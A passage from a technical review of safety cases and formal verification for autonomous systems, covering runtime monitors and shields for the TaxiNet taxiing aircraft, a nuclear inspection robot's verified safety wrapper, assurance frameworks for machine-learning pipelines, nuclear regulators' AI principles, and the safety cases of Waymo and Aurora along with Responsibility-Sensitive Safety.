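The expression in the inner brackets is the warehouse robot's stopping distance. At 5 m/s it is 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 m, over which the aircraft drifts sideways by about 5.99 m. The monitor must therefore switch within 2.01 m of the centreline. The aircraft stops just inside the edge with a limit of 2 m, but almost a metre beyond it with a limit of 3 m. At 6 m/s the sideways drift is 8.2 m, so no limit works, even if the monitor switches on the centreline.

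The monitor also needs a measurement of the aircraft's position. TaxiNet's average error in distance was about 1.2 m in the tests by Păsăreanu and colleagues. If the monitor used TaxiNet and TaxiNet's reading was 1.2 m too low, the monitor would switch at 3.2 m, which is too late. The engineers would have to lower the limit by the largest error they expect or give the monitor a separate sensor.

### Measured error rates in place of the network

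A monitor that depends on imperfect perception will sometimes fail, so the engineers need to know how often. Păsăreanu and colleagues estimated this without analysing the inside of the network or modelling the camera. They replaced both with a table of measured error rates:

1. They divided the taxiway into five bands and the heading into three (left, straight and right), which gives 15 states. Leaving the taxiway and turning more than 35° are error states.
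2. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images from known positions and counted its answers. For example, when the aircraft pointed straight ahead, TaxiNet answered "straight" for 4,748 of 7,035 images (67.5%), "left" for 30.4% and "right" for 2.1%.
3. They combined these rates with simple models of the controller and the aircraft's motion. The result is a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state.
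4. They used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to compute the chance of reaching an error state.

The table's size depends on the number of possible outputs, so the method works for a network of any size. PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds to analyse runs of 30 steps.

The team also modelled a monitor that examines values inside the network. They had used 5,554 other images to find patterns in these values that accompany errors of more than 1 m or 5°. When the monitor detects such a pattern, it rejects the image and the system takes another. After ten rejections in a row, the system aborts. The monitor rejected 17.9% of the images. On the rest, TaxiNet chose the right band 66% of the time, up from 62%, and the right heading 76% of the time, up from 70%.

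Păsăreanu and colleagues plotted the resulting risks on graphs, but anyone can work out the first few moves from the rates they published. The aircraft starts on the centreline and points straight ahead. It needs at least three moves to leave the taxiway, and the likeliest route is to the right:

| Mistaken command | Chance without the monitor | Chance with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Turn right from the centreline | 26.6% | 23.7% |
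| Go straight while pointing right | 19.9% | 14.9% |
| Go straight again near the right-hand edge | 17.2% | 11.1% |
| All three in a row | 0.91% | 0.39% |

The equivalent route to the left adds less than 0.01 percentage points, so the total risk is 0.91% without the monitor and 0.40% with it. The monitor also reduces the chance of turning too far within two moves from 0.98% to 0.43%. Both risks fall by more than half, but they remain far too high for an aircraft in service and grow with every further move.

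The measured rates are uncertain because they come from a finite number of images, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the final probabilities. These calculations were much harder, and the tool could not get beyond four steps in two hours.

### A monitor that does not trust the network

*Assumption Generation* instead lets TaxiNet's estimates be arbitrarily wrong. An algorithm finds every sequence of estimates that could lead the controller to steer the aircraft into an error state, and the monitor aborts before such a sequence is complete. PRISM confirmed that the monitored system never reaches an error state in the model. The monitor is small, with seven states for a taxiway divided into three bands and 301 for one divided into 101.

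The proof works even though the monitor receives only the estimates, not the true position, because the model has a known starting point and the aircraft always moves exactly as commanded. The estimates determine the commands, and the commands determine where the aircraft must be, as in dead reckoning. A gust of wind or a slipping tyre would make the real aircraft move differently from its commands, and the proof would no longer apply to it.

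The monitor also aborts too often for long journeys. The chance that it has stopped the aircraft approaches 100% as the run gets longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network. The proof removes the need to trust TaxiNet for safety, but the operator still needs an accurate network to get the aircraft to the runway.

### A safety case that changes during taxiing

Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate risks before the aircraft moves. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, built a model that updates confidence in a safety claim while the aircraft taxis. The model is part of what they call a dynamic assurance case, in which some of the evidence changes during operation. The measure of confidence can change several times a second because a computer acts on it, while the written argument changes only between journeys because it is meant to convince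 people.

The claim is that the aircraft is within 2 m of the runway's centreline. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), which uses the same example, shows where this claim fits in the wider safety argument. The hazard is exceeding the permitted distance, which could lead to the aircraft running off the side of the runway. Causes include a faulty controller and centreline markings that are not visible to the camera.

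Asaadi and colleagues divided the width of the runway into nine bands. Their model, a dynamic Bayesian network, assigns a probability to each band using the previous position, TaxiNet's latest estimates, the current image and a check for unusual images. It can predict up to six steps of 0.33 s ahead. They based this period of about two seconds on how long the aircraft takes to leave the runway after it passes the 2 m limit.

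If the model gives a probability of at least 30% that the aircraft is beyond 2 m, the claim no longer holds. The system translates its confidence into a command to continue, slow down or stop. The team chose the 30% threshold based on its industrial partners' judgement. A lower threshold would make the aircraft stop more often, and a higher one would increase the risk of a runway overrun.

In flight-simulator tests, the model detected many departures that TaxiNet missed. One version of TaxiNet did especially badly under an overcast sky at 12:15 pm. When the aircraft was beyond 2 m, TaxiNet's estimate showed this only 1% of the time, whereas the model detected it 99% of the time. However, the model wrongly rejected the claim in 20% of the cases in which the aircraft was within the limit, while TaxiNet raised no false alarms.

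The 30% threshold may not stop the aircraft even when the model gives no information about its position. According to Asaadi and colleagues, the model spreads its probability evenly when the observations are unlike its training data. Seven of the nine bands lie within 2 m of the centreline, so an even spread would put the probability of being beyond 2 m at 2/9, or 22%, which is below the threshold. The system would then have to rely on its check for unusual images or on a separate rule to stop the aircraft.

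### When the light changes

Păsăreanu and colleagues assumed that the aircraft would meet the same mix of images as in their tests. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, showed how much depends on this assumption. They separated bright images from dark ones and found that TaxiNet identified the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. They then built a Markov chain for each condition and calculated the worst-case chance of an error over 40 steps, for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead:

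| Light | Chance of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times the true figure for a bright day and little more than half the true figure for a dark one. An operator could use the separate results to restrict the system to bright conditions, but the safety case would then need evidence that the aircraft can recognise when the light is too poor. Watson and colleagues also derived a rule for conditions that change unpredictably. If the chance of an error in each period is at most ε in any light, the chance of at least one error over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. Their method still needs images from every condition, so it offers no protection against conditions missing from the images.

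Poor light also makes mistakes cluster. The 0.91% figure comes from multiplying the chances of three mistakes, which assumes that they are independent. But consecutive images show nearly the same scene, so glare that causes TaxiNet to make one mistake will probably cause another. If the three mistakes overlapped as much as their individual rates allow, the risk could reach 17.2%, the chance of the least likely mistake.

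### Shields that block single commands

Some recent designs intervene before a full handover is necessary. A shield is a runtime monitor that blocks individual commands and leaves the main controller to choose among the rest. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) has the network report a set of possible positions instead of a single one. The shield permits a command only if it is safe for every position in the set. The paper tunes the sets to contain the true position with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and tests the method with 5,500 images from a simulated robot on a taxiway.

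The shield generally reduced the risk of leaving the taxiway. But higher probabilities require larger sets, and sometimes no command is safe for every position in a large set, which leaves the robot stuck. At 95% this seldom happened, and the robot completed more runs than with an ordinary shield that treated the network's output as correct. At 99% and above, it was often stuck and completed fewer.

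The shield can also undermine its own guarantee, because it changes where the aircraft goes and the 95% figure holds for positions that occur as often as they did in the calibration images. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, avoided this problem by estimating error rates separately for each position. They also replaced each rate with an interval, to allow for the limited number of images, and tracked all the beliefs about the aircraft's position that fit its history.

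In 20-step simulations based on TaxiNet's errors, the aircraft failed in 25.5% of runs and got stuck in another 21.5%. With a simpler shield that used single error rates, it failed in 35.5% and got stuck in 15.5%. The formal guarantee weakens quickly with time. At the strictest setting Scarbro and Mangal tested, each step has at least a 95% probability of being safe, so the guarantee for 20 steps is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. They acknowledge that such a bound can become useless even when the system performs well in practice.

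Neither shield includes a backup controller for a stuck aircraft. The aircraft could stop or call a human operator, but a safety proof would have to show that it still has room to do so. Otherwise the shield may run out of safe commands when it is already too late for the backup to recover.

*GUARDIAN* (2026) uses neural network verification to bound where the aircraft could be when someone has tampered with its images, and then corrects unsafe commands. In a simulated run, it kept the aircraft on the runway and needed about 0.03 s per step, which fits within the 0.33 s steps that Asaadi and colleagues used. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses a taxiing shield as small decision trees that an engineer can read. The trees take the aircraft's heading and distance from the centreline as inputs, so they are only as reliable as those measurements.

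### When the monitor and the network fail together

A monitor adds little if it fails whenever the network does. Păsăreanu and colleagues modelled a monitor that reads TaxiNet's internal values, and Asaadi and colleagues built one that uses the same camera images as the network. A dirty lens or unfamiliar glare could therefore mislead both the network and its monitor.

The ten retries in the Markov chain show how much the independence assumption matters. If each image independently has a 17.9% chance of rejection, the chance of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. In fog, the first rejection makes the other nine likely, so the system could abort far more often than the model predicts. An abort is still safe if the aircraft can stop. Shared errors that the monitor accepts are more dangerous because nothing triggers the backup.

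The usual solution is to make the monitor different from the network. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend diversity and several layers of defence, in which simpler guards watch over any guard that uses machine learning. A satellite-navigation receiver, for example, could locate a taxiing aircraft regardless of the light. The receiver would have its own errors, and the safety case would need evidence that they seldom coincide with TaxiNet's. Testers could record both sensors in fog, in darkness and on worn markings, and count how often both are wrong in the same direction.

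## A nuclear inspection robot whose safety case is rebuilt from verification results

In the taxiing example, software updated the confidence in a claim, but people still had to write and revise the argument around it. This mostly manual work is costly and prone to error, so a safety case can become out of date as the system changes. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes generating part of the argument from verification results and regenerating it when the results change.

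Their example is a small ground robot in a nuclear store. It visits four waypoints in a fixed order, measures the radiation at each and sends the readings to a remote station. It has to keep out of forbidden zones, such as known radiation hot spots, and end the mission early if its battery runs low. A controller called the safety wrapper sits between the navigation software and the motors, and it has three modes:

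- In Patrol mode, the robot follows its route at full speed.
- If the radiation exceeds a first threshold, the wrapper switches to Caution mode. The robot continues more slowly and ignores the operator's commands.
- If the radiation exceeds a second, higher threshold, the wrapper switches to Emergency Retrieval mode. The robot halts and waits for someone to fetch it.

### Checking the controller's logic

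The team drew the controller in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software. RoboChart's tool translates the diagrams into CSP, a mathematical language for systems that exchange events. A model checker called FDR then compares the result with the requirements.

The wrapper must never deadlock, which means reaching a state with no possible next event, and it must be deterministic, so that the same events always lead to the same responses. FDR confirmed both properties after exploring 209 states and 415 transitions, or 624 transitions with time included. Other requirements cover the order of the waypoints, block operator commands outside Patrol mode, and forbid the robot from leaving Emergency Retrieval by itself.

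The requirement for switching modes looks like this in simplified notation:

reading?level → speed!2 if level is green, speed!1 if amber, speed!0 if red

The question mark stands for an input and the exclamation mark for an output, so the matching speed command has to follow each reading. FDR checks that the specification allows every sequence of events the wrapper can produce. This rules out a wrong command, but a wrapper that stopped after a reading would still pass because it would produce no forbidden sequence. The deadlock check helps to detect that failure. This version of the requirement also has no time limit, so it does not establish how quickly the robot slows down.

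### Computing the chances of a successful mission

FDR treats a rare radiation spike like any other reading. To calculate how likely different outcomes are, the team built a second model in PRISM, the probabilistic model checker that Păsăreanu and colleagues used for TaxiNet. In this model, the robot has a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone on each move. The reading at the next waypoint has a 90% chance of being safe, an 8% chance of being at warning level and a 2% chance of being critical. The battery starts at 100% and loses 20 points per move in Patrol mode or 10 in Caution mode. The robot does not set off with less than 30% charge.

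In PRISM's notation, P = ? asks for a probability, F means "eventually" and G means "always". The variable loc is 4 after a successful mission and 5 if the robot has entered a forbidden zone. The published model gives these results:

| Question | Notation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the mission to succeed? | P = ? [F loc = 4] | 93.2% |
| How likely is the robot to enter a forbidden zone? | P = ? [F loc = 5] | 3.9% |
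| How likely is it to avoid forbidden zones throughout? | P = ? [G loc ≠ 5] | 96.1% |
| How likely is the battery to fall below 30%? | P = ? [F batt < 30] | 83.2% |
| How many radiation exposures should one expect before the mission ends? | R{"dose"} = ? [F loc ≥ 4] | Infinite |

The first result is easy to check by hand. Each of the four moves has a 99% chance of avoiding a forbidden zone. Each of the three stops along the way has a 2% chance of a critical reading, and half of these readings halt the robot, so it has a 99% chance of continuing from each stop. The chance of success is therefore 0.99⁴ × 0.99³, or 93.2%.

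PRISM chooses at random whether the navigator or the wrapper acts first, so only half of the critical readings halt the robot. If the navigator goes first, the robot drives on and a new reading replaces the critical one. The FDR specification forbids this by requiring the matching speed command to come straight after the reading, so the PRISM and FDR models describe slightly different robots. If the wrapper always acted first, the robot would stop whenever it should, but its chance of success would fall to 0.99⁴ × 0.98³, or 90.4%.

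The battery result mostly reflects normal missions. Four moves at full speed use 80 percentage points of charge, leaving 20%. The model compares the battery with the threshold only before each move, and at the last check the battery still has 40%. The expected number of exposures is infinite because a robot halted in Emergency Retrieval never reaches a state that the model counts as the end of the mission. PRISM assigns an infinite value whenever there is any chance that the robot never reaches such a state.

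Abeywickrama and colleagues also list six properties of the wrapper. Three specify the robot's speed in each mode, and they hold. For example, P ≥ 1 [G (sw = 1 ⇒ vel = 1)] means the robot always moves slowly in Caution mode. The other three, at least as written, are false in the published model.

One property is supposed to guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode. Its formula, P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 ∧ sw = 1)], instead means that the robot is certain at some point to get a warning-level reading while in Caution mode. But four readings give at most a 28% chance of encountering such radiation. The formula for critical radiation has the same fault. The third property is meant to show that the operator's commands have no effect outside Patrol mode, but it uses a variable that records whether the operator has ever given a command, so a harmless command in Patrol mode followed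 by a switch to Caution violates it.

A better formula for the first property would be P ≥ 1 [G (rad = 1 ⇒ F sw ≥ 1)], which requires the robot to leave Patrol mode at some point after every warning-level reading. The published model would fail this too, because the robot can drive on before the wrapper reacts, but this failure would point to a real problem in the model.

### Turning results into claims

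The team's plugin, PRISM2GSN, builds the argument in three steps:

1. It waits for an engineer to save the file that contains the properties.
2. It runs PRISM on the model and extracts the result for each property.
3. It writes an argument in Goal Structuring Notation for AdvoCATE, a NASA tool for building assurance cases.

The argument's main claim is that the robot's model satisfies all the properties. Each property has its own claim below this one, with the formula as context and PRISM's result as evidence.

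Suppose the engineers learn that the chance of entering a forbidden zone is 2% per move instead of 1%. The chance of success falls from 93.2% to 89.5%, and the regenerated argument shows the new figure. But the plugin responds to changes in the properties file, so an engineer who edits only the model would also have to save the properties file again. Someone must also decide whether 89.5% is good enough, because P = ? returns only a number. If the engineers instead wrote P ≥ 0.9 [F loc = 4], the claim would change from true to false and they would know they had to act.

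Automatic generation avoids copying errors and keeps each result next to its formula, but it cannot check whether the formula matches what the engineers intended. If verification showed the claim about Caution mode to be false, the engineers might search the robot for a fault that was in the formula.

Some claims also depend on evidence that is available only once the robot is operating. The engineers tag these claims by hand after the plugin has generated the argument. A tag can contain an assumption for a runtime monitor to check, a minimum level of confidence (such as 0.95) or the estimated cost of producing new evidence. The label "DeferredEvidence" marks a claim whose evidence is still to come. If a monitor later detected a failed assumption, the claim's status would change to "Reopened", and then to "EvidenceProvided" once there was new evidence. After a software update, the engineers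 would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and use the cost and safety importance of each to decide what to recheck first.

Most of this is still planned, because the team has built only the design-time phase, and the monitors do not exist yet. Engineers have to link the RoboChart results to the argument by hand. The robot has no learned component. Abeywickrama and colleagues demonstrate the plugin on one illustrative scenario and do not measure whether it saves work or prevents mistakes.

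Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, have since automated the RoboChart link. Engineers write each requirement in a template, and software translates it for FDR, PRISM or the theorem prover Isabelle, runs the check and inserts the result into the assurance case. Filling in the templates is the only manual step, and it requires judgement. For example, a gas-detecting robot must drop a flag when it finds a dangerous gas. The template states this as a rule that the event "flag" follows the event "stop", so an engineer has to know that "stop" represents the detection of gas. Rafiq, Bishop and Watson (2026), in *Model-driven assurance for robotic controllers*, used a similar workflow to verify 29 behaviours of a tunnel inspection robot, including its responses to gas and flooding.

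### Starting from the hazards

PRISM2GSN starts with properties engineers have already chosen, so it cannot reveal a hazard they overlooked. Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues started with the hazards instead in *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance* (2021). Their rover explores a square grid indoors, visits places hotter than expected and recharges when necessary. The team used AdvoCATE to identify 25 hazards, then changed the design to deal with them. For example, the rover now goes to recharge unless it has enough battery power to reach its next goal and then the charger.

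The team expressed 28 requirements in a restricted form of English that software can translate into logic. "Navigation shall always satisfy battery > 0" is one of them. The results for the three main requirements were mixed:

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| The rover never runs out of battery | Proved for the navigation system in under 20 seconds |
| It never hits an obstacle | Not proved for the whole rover, but the planner never plans a route through a known obstacle |
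| It visits every hot spot it can reach | Proved on a 3 × 3 grid in minutes and a 4 × 4 grid in hours; larger grids did not finish after several days |

The collision proof failed for the whole rover because the team had no formal model of the vision system. The planner's proof used a different method, Event-B, which does not have to examine every state and so avoids the state explosion that made the model checker fail on large grids.

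In the safety case, the battery proof needs supporting claims about its specification, tools and assumptions, as the warehouse robot's stopping proof did. The rover's models must also be consistent with each other, and the team checked this by hand where it had no automatic method. The nuclear robot needs the same check, since its FDR and PRISM models are inconsistent about whether it can keep driving after a critical reading.

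Bourbouh and colleagues' method makes the purpose of each proof clear, because the argument leads from a hazard to a requirement and then to the evidence. It also takes more work, because AdvoCATE generated only the skeleton of the argument, and the team extended it and entered some results by hand. They describe much of the integration as ad hoc.

### Safety claims in a machine-learning pipeline

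Neither robot uses a model that its developers retrain every week. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes a Composable Assurance Framework for such models. Each dataset or model carries machine-readable records called formal safety assertions. Each record contains an identifier for the property, a description, the measurement method, the value, the evidence and the context. The evidence includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the exact file, so developers cannot reuse an old model's record for its replacement.

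The framework has three kinds of rules for these records. Propagation rules update a claim when something changes, aggregation rules combine claims about several components, and dependency rules make one claim valid only if others are.

Zhao illustrates them with a chatbot that uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means that it looks up documents and bases its answers on them. It starts with 8,000 documents that have a factual accuracy of 0.95. The developers add 2,000 documents from a less reliable source, with an accuracy of 0.80. The propagation rule calculates the new accuracy as a weighted average:

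(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92.

The developers then train the model that finds relevant documents. A dependency rule accepts the model's performance scores only if the logged training error stayed below a set limit for the last ten rounds. At release, a policy checks all the required records and blocks the chatbot if any fails.

Monitoring continues after release. In the example, the chatbot's factual error rate rises from 2% to 5% in a sample of 1,000 answers. The policy requires an alert at 3% and a return to the previous version above 4%, so the system does both automatically. This comes much closer to a self-updating safety case than the nuclear robot's unfinished monitors do, though Zhao presents only a prototype and one worked example. The sample is also rather small for such decisions, because a 95% confidence interval around 5% runs from below 4% to above 6%.

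"Formal" means less here than it does for FDR. The format and the rules are exact, but the values usually come from tests, and nothing proves that a rule is correct. For example, the 0.92 is a sound average over documents, but if most users ask about the new material, the accuracy they get is closer to 0.80.

Zhao's rule for combining two models that vote can also overstate their robustness. It gives the pair the lower of their two scores, so models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 together get 0.6, which Zhao calls conservative. But if the pair answers only when both models agree, they might both be right on as few as 40% of the inputs, because one can fail on 20% and the other on a different 40%. An engineer would have to justify each rule in the safety case, like any other step in the argument.

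Zhao acknowledges that such records work best for things people can measure with some certainty. For matters such as ethical review, Zhao suggests adding an expert's digitally signed judgement, which the policy can require before release.

### Making the argument itself a proof

The robot studies use proofs as evidence within an argument that people read and judge. A more ambitious idea is to write the argument in formal logic too, so that software can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises. For the nuclear robot, the premises might be that an amber reading leads to slow driving and that slow driving keeps the radiation dose acceptable. A proof checker could confirm that, given these premises, an amber reading leads to an acceptable dose. Somebody would still have to judge whether slow driving does keep the dose acceptable, since a slower robot spends longer near the source.

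Isabelle/SACM supports safety-case arguments inside the Isabelle theorem prover. Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019) propose machine-checked logic as a remedy for fallacies in safety cases, but acknowledge that people are the main readers. In 2010, John Rushby proposed that engineers translate as much of a safety case as possible into logic and leave experts to review the rest. He added in 2013 that reviewers could remove an assumption and see whether the proof failed.

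*Formal Assurance Arguments* (Graydon, 2015) surveyed 20 papers on formalising such arguments and found no substantial evidence that formalisation helps, or even that there is a problem for it to solve. One of Graydon's examples shows why a valid proof may be worthless. Given the premises that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, a computer can prove that the Desert Bank is next to a river, because it does not detect that "bank" has a different meaning in each premise.

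A proof checker finds errors in the form of an argument, not in what its words mean. Earlier researchers found 45 fallacies in three real safety arguments. The most common type was using the wrong reasons for a claim (16 cases), followed by misleading language (10), and none of the seven types was strictly an error of form. The nuclear robot's formula for Caution mode is a similar error, since PRISM can evaluate the formula correctly even though it doesn't match its English description.

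Formal logic also has a drawback, because managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors may be unable to read it. Graydon proposed experiments to compare the drawbacks and benefits, such as timing volunteers as they review an argument with and without automatic checks for errors of form.

Rushby had partly anticipated the objection. Theorem provers had found subtle flaws in Rushby's own proofs, and Rushby argued that safety cases might contain similar flaws and that automatic checks would leave experts more time to examine the premises. Rushby also called for experiments. According to Graydon, Rushby was the only surveyed researcher who treated the benefit as a hypothesis.

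When two people reviewed the same safety arguments, each missed fallacies that the other found. Such unreliability is a good reason to use more than one reviewer, but a weak argument for using formal logic, because a proof checker would probably have missed those fallacies too.

The case for automatic updating is stronger. Yan and colleagues suggest that a robot which adapts its own software could update its assurance case before making a change, and reject the change if it would make the robot unsafe. A computer would need to process the argument's structure and evidence, but the claims could stay in plain English. Graydon's objection does not affect the use of proofs as evidence either, a subject the survey deliberately left out. Even the deductive steps that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend in *Assurance 2.0* can be written in ordinary words instead of symbols.

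### What the nuclear regulators ask for

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), Britain (ONR) and the United States (NRC) published joint principles for AI. ONR's *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024) describes them as the first that international regulators have produced together on the subject. The principles are not requirements or official guidance, and each regulator still makes its own decisions.

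CNSC, ONR and NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) groups AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy they have. The most demanding group consists of systems whose failure could be serious and whose output people may not have time to check. The regulators want developers to:

- begin with existing nuclear safety standards and identify what they do not cover for AI
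- use the simplest suitable technology, which may mean not using AI
- limit the AI's inputs and outputs with conventional systems, and have several independent layers of protection
- plan how people will monitor the AI and take over from it, since they may stop checking a system that usually works
- watch for changes in the data and in the AI's performance after deployment
- document the safety case so that users, developers and regulators can all understand it

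The last point supports Graydon's concern about readers. The regulators also hold that there is no way to calculate the probability that an AI component will fail, and that testing alone cannot provide significant assurance for most AI systems. Confidence may therefore have to come from the design of the system around the AI.

The nuclear robot's wrapper fits that advice because it is a simple controller that can override the navigation software. But CNSC, ONR and NRC define AI as technology that learns from data or experience, and the robot does not learn. They also distinguish autonomy from automation, which follows fixed rules. For example, a reactor protection system responds when a measurement crosses a limit. The robot's mode changes are automation in this sense.

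Abeywickrama and colleagues match the robot's three modes to three of the regulators' four groups, but the match is imprecise. They place Caution mode in the group for systems whose output people can check before anyone acts on it, yet in that mode the robot slows down by itself and ignores its operator. The principles would apply more directly if the developers gave the robot a learned navigator. The wrapper could then limit what the navigator does, provided that the wrapper's radiation readings did not depend on the navigator.

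## Driverless cars: safety cases in commercial use

The taxiing aircraft and the inspection robot are research projects. Driverless taxis and trucks already run on public roads, and their operators use safety cases to decide when a vehicle can operate without a human driver. The largest operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered more than 270 million miles with no one at the wheel. Aurora launched driverless trucks in Texas in 2025. Both companies have published the structure of their safety cases, but not the full cases.

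### How Waymo and Aurora build their cases

The top claim in Waymo's safety case is "absence of unreasonable risk", the car industry's usual definition of safety. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) divides hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle's design, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how it drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. Operational hazards come from running the service, such as a malicious person getting into the car.

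*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) describes the twelve criteria that form the branches of Waymo's safety case. Several concern driving, including predicted crash rates, obedience to traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians, and stops that block traffic. Others concern development, such as whether engineers have finished the hazard analysis and dealt with every reported bug. Waymo has to argue that each criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the cars meet it.

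One of Waymo's criteria covers conflicts that another road user starts. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) compares the software with NIEON, a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are already on the conflict. The software has to do at least as well as NIEON overall in each group of scenarios. It can do worse in a single scenario and still pass, so Waymo uses other methods to examine individual events.

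Waymo writes its arguments as tables in plain English, without GSN diagrams. The tables have a column for limitations and another for counter-arguments, where the writers record the alternatives they rejected and why. Waymo added these columns because critics had warned that safety cases encourage their writers to look only for favourable evidence. The team that writes the case is also separate from the teams that run the tests.

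Aurora's safety case has five claims under its top claim. The company selects the claims that matter for each use (Aurora, 2022). It needs about 200 claims for a truck with a human operator on board, almost 500 for one without an operator, and about 550 for one that a customer owns and runs. Aurora assigns each claim to a team that has to produce the evidence. For example, the operations staff supply training procedures, and the engineers supply performance reports.

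| | Waymo | Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The service poses no unreasonable risk | The vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads" |
| Main branches | Twelve criteria across three layers of hazards | The vehicle is proficient, fail-safe and resilient; problems lead to improvements; the company is trustworthy |
| Typical evidence | Simulated conflicts, predicted crash rates, hazard analyses, road data from earlier releases | Performance reports, fault handling, training records, incident procedures |
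| Who approves | An internal Safety Board, on the advice of a steering committee | An internal Safety Review Board of senior leaders |

Besides giving or refusing approval, Waymo's board sets the maximum mileage, its distribution among cities, and how quickly new software reaches the fleet. Aurora's board can also give or refuse approval, attach conditions, or postpone an operation.

Waymo's approach partly solves the problem that AI systems change too often for a traditional safety case. The case argues that the review process is sound, and every new release goes through that process. But if none of the twelve criteria covers a hazard, the process won't check for it in any release.

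Outsiders can inspect the structure of these arguments but can't check whether they succeed. The 2025 paper by Favarò and colleagues gives no numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. It also acknowledges that nobody can yet add all the risks into one number, so Waymo's managers use judgement to combine the twelve results.

### What UL 4600 requires

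The main standard for driverless car safety cases is UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL. Older car standards cover faulty hardware and software (ISO 26262) and functions that are inadequate even when nothing breaks (ISO 21448). According to *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026), these older standards are insufficient for highly automated vehicles.

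UL 4600 requires a developer to write a safety case, and UL says the standard prescribes the topics the case must address. It does not prescribe a design or a pass mark for driving. Its long lists of prompts remind engineers of hazards they might forget, such as physical damage to a sensor. According to the scope text on GlobalSpec, the lists are not exhaustive and the requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case, so a company can conform to the standard and still overlook something.

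The developer's experts assess the technical substance of the safety case, while a separate assessor mainly audits whether it is complete and traceable. Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* adds that the developer does not have to make the case public. The assessor's report states how far the developer has met the standard but does not describe the contents of the case.

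The third edition (March 2023) extended the standard to autonomous trucks. UL says it also defines safety performance indicators more precisely and adds requirements for how a vehicle behaves after an incident. Safety performance indicators measure whether a claim still holds once the vehicle is in service.

### A formal rule for following distance

Most of the evidence in these cases comes from tests and analysis, but part of driving is simple enough for a proof. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, is a set of formal rules for keeping out of collisions. Its best-known rule gives the minimum gap between two cars in the same lane:

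d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

- v_r is the speed of the rear car, which has to keep the gap.
- v_f is the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b is the weakest braking the rear car will apply afterwards.
- B is the hardest the front car might brake.

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

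Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 s, and the rear car accelerates by up to 2 m/s². It brakes at no less than 4 m/s², and the front car at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car speeds up for half a second, covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 21²/8 = 55.125 m to stop, for a total of 65.375 m. The front car needs at least 20²/16 = 25 m. The gap must therefore be

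65.375 − 25 = 40.375 m, or about 40.4 m.

While the gap is larger than the minimum, the rear car may drive as it likes within its limits. Once the gap shrinks to the minimum, the car has ρ seconds to start the braking that RSS calls the proper response. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) states the theorem behind this rule, which is that no collision occurs during the proper response if the distance condition is true when it begins.

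The proof treats each car as a black box, so nobody has to analyse the neural networks that plan its route. Engineers can put the rule in a runtime monitor and have a backup controller apply the brakes, as in the Simplex architecture. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a related approach, in which the planner learns from expert drivers but has to obey fixed rules called invariants. One invariant is to stop at red lights, which a truck can do only if it recognises the light.

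RSS proves that the car will not cause a collision if it perceives the situation correctly and the assumed limits hold. As with the warehouse robot's stopping proof, the rest of the safety case has to support these conditions. It also has to cover everything outside the rule, from tyre failures to hackers. In Aurora's structure, the theorem would support the claim that the vehicle is proficient in normal operation. Loss of braking power would come under the fail-safe claim.

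### Objections to RSS

Critics can object that RSS settles who is to blame instead of preventing harm. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes the goal as guaranteeing that a car will not cause an accident, not that it will never be in one. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) illustrates this exclusion with a "no comet" assumption, under which the car behind is not responsible for the crash if a comet instantly stops the car in front.

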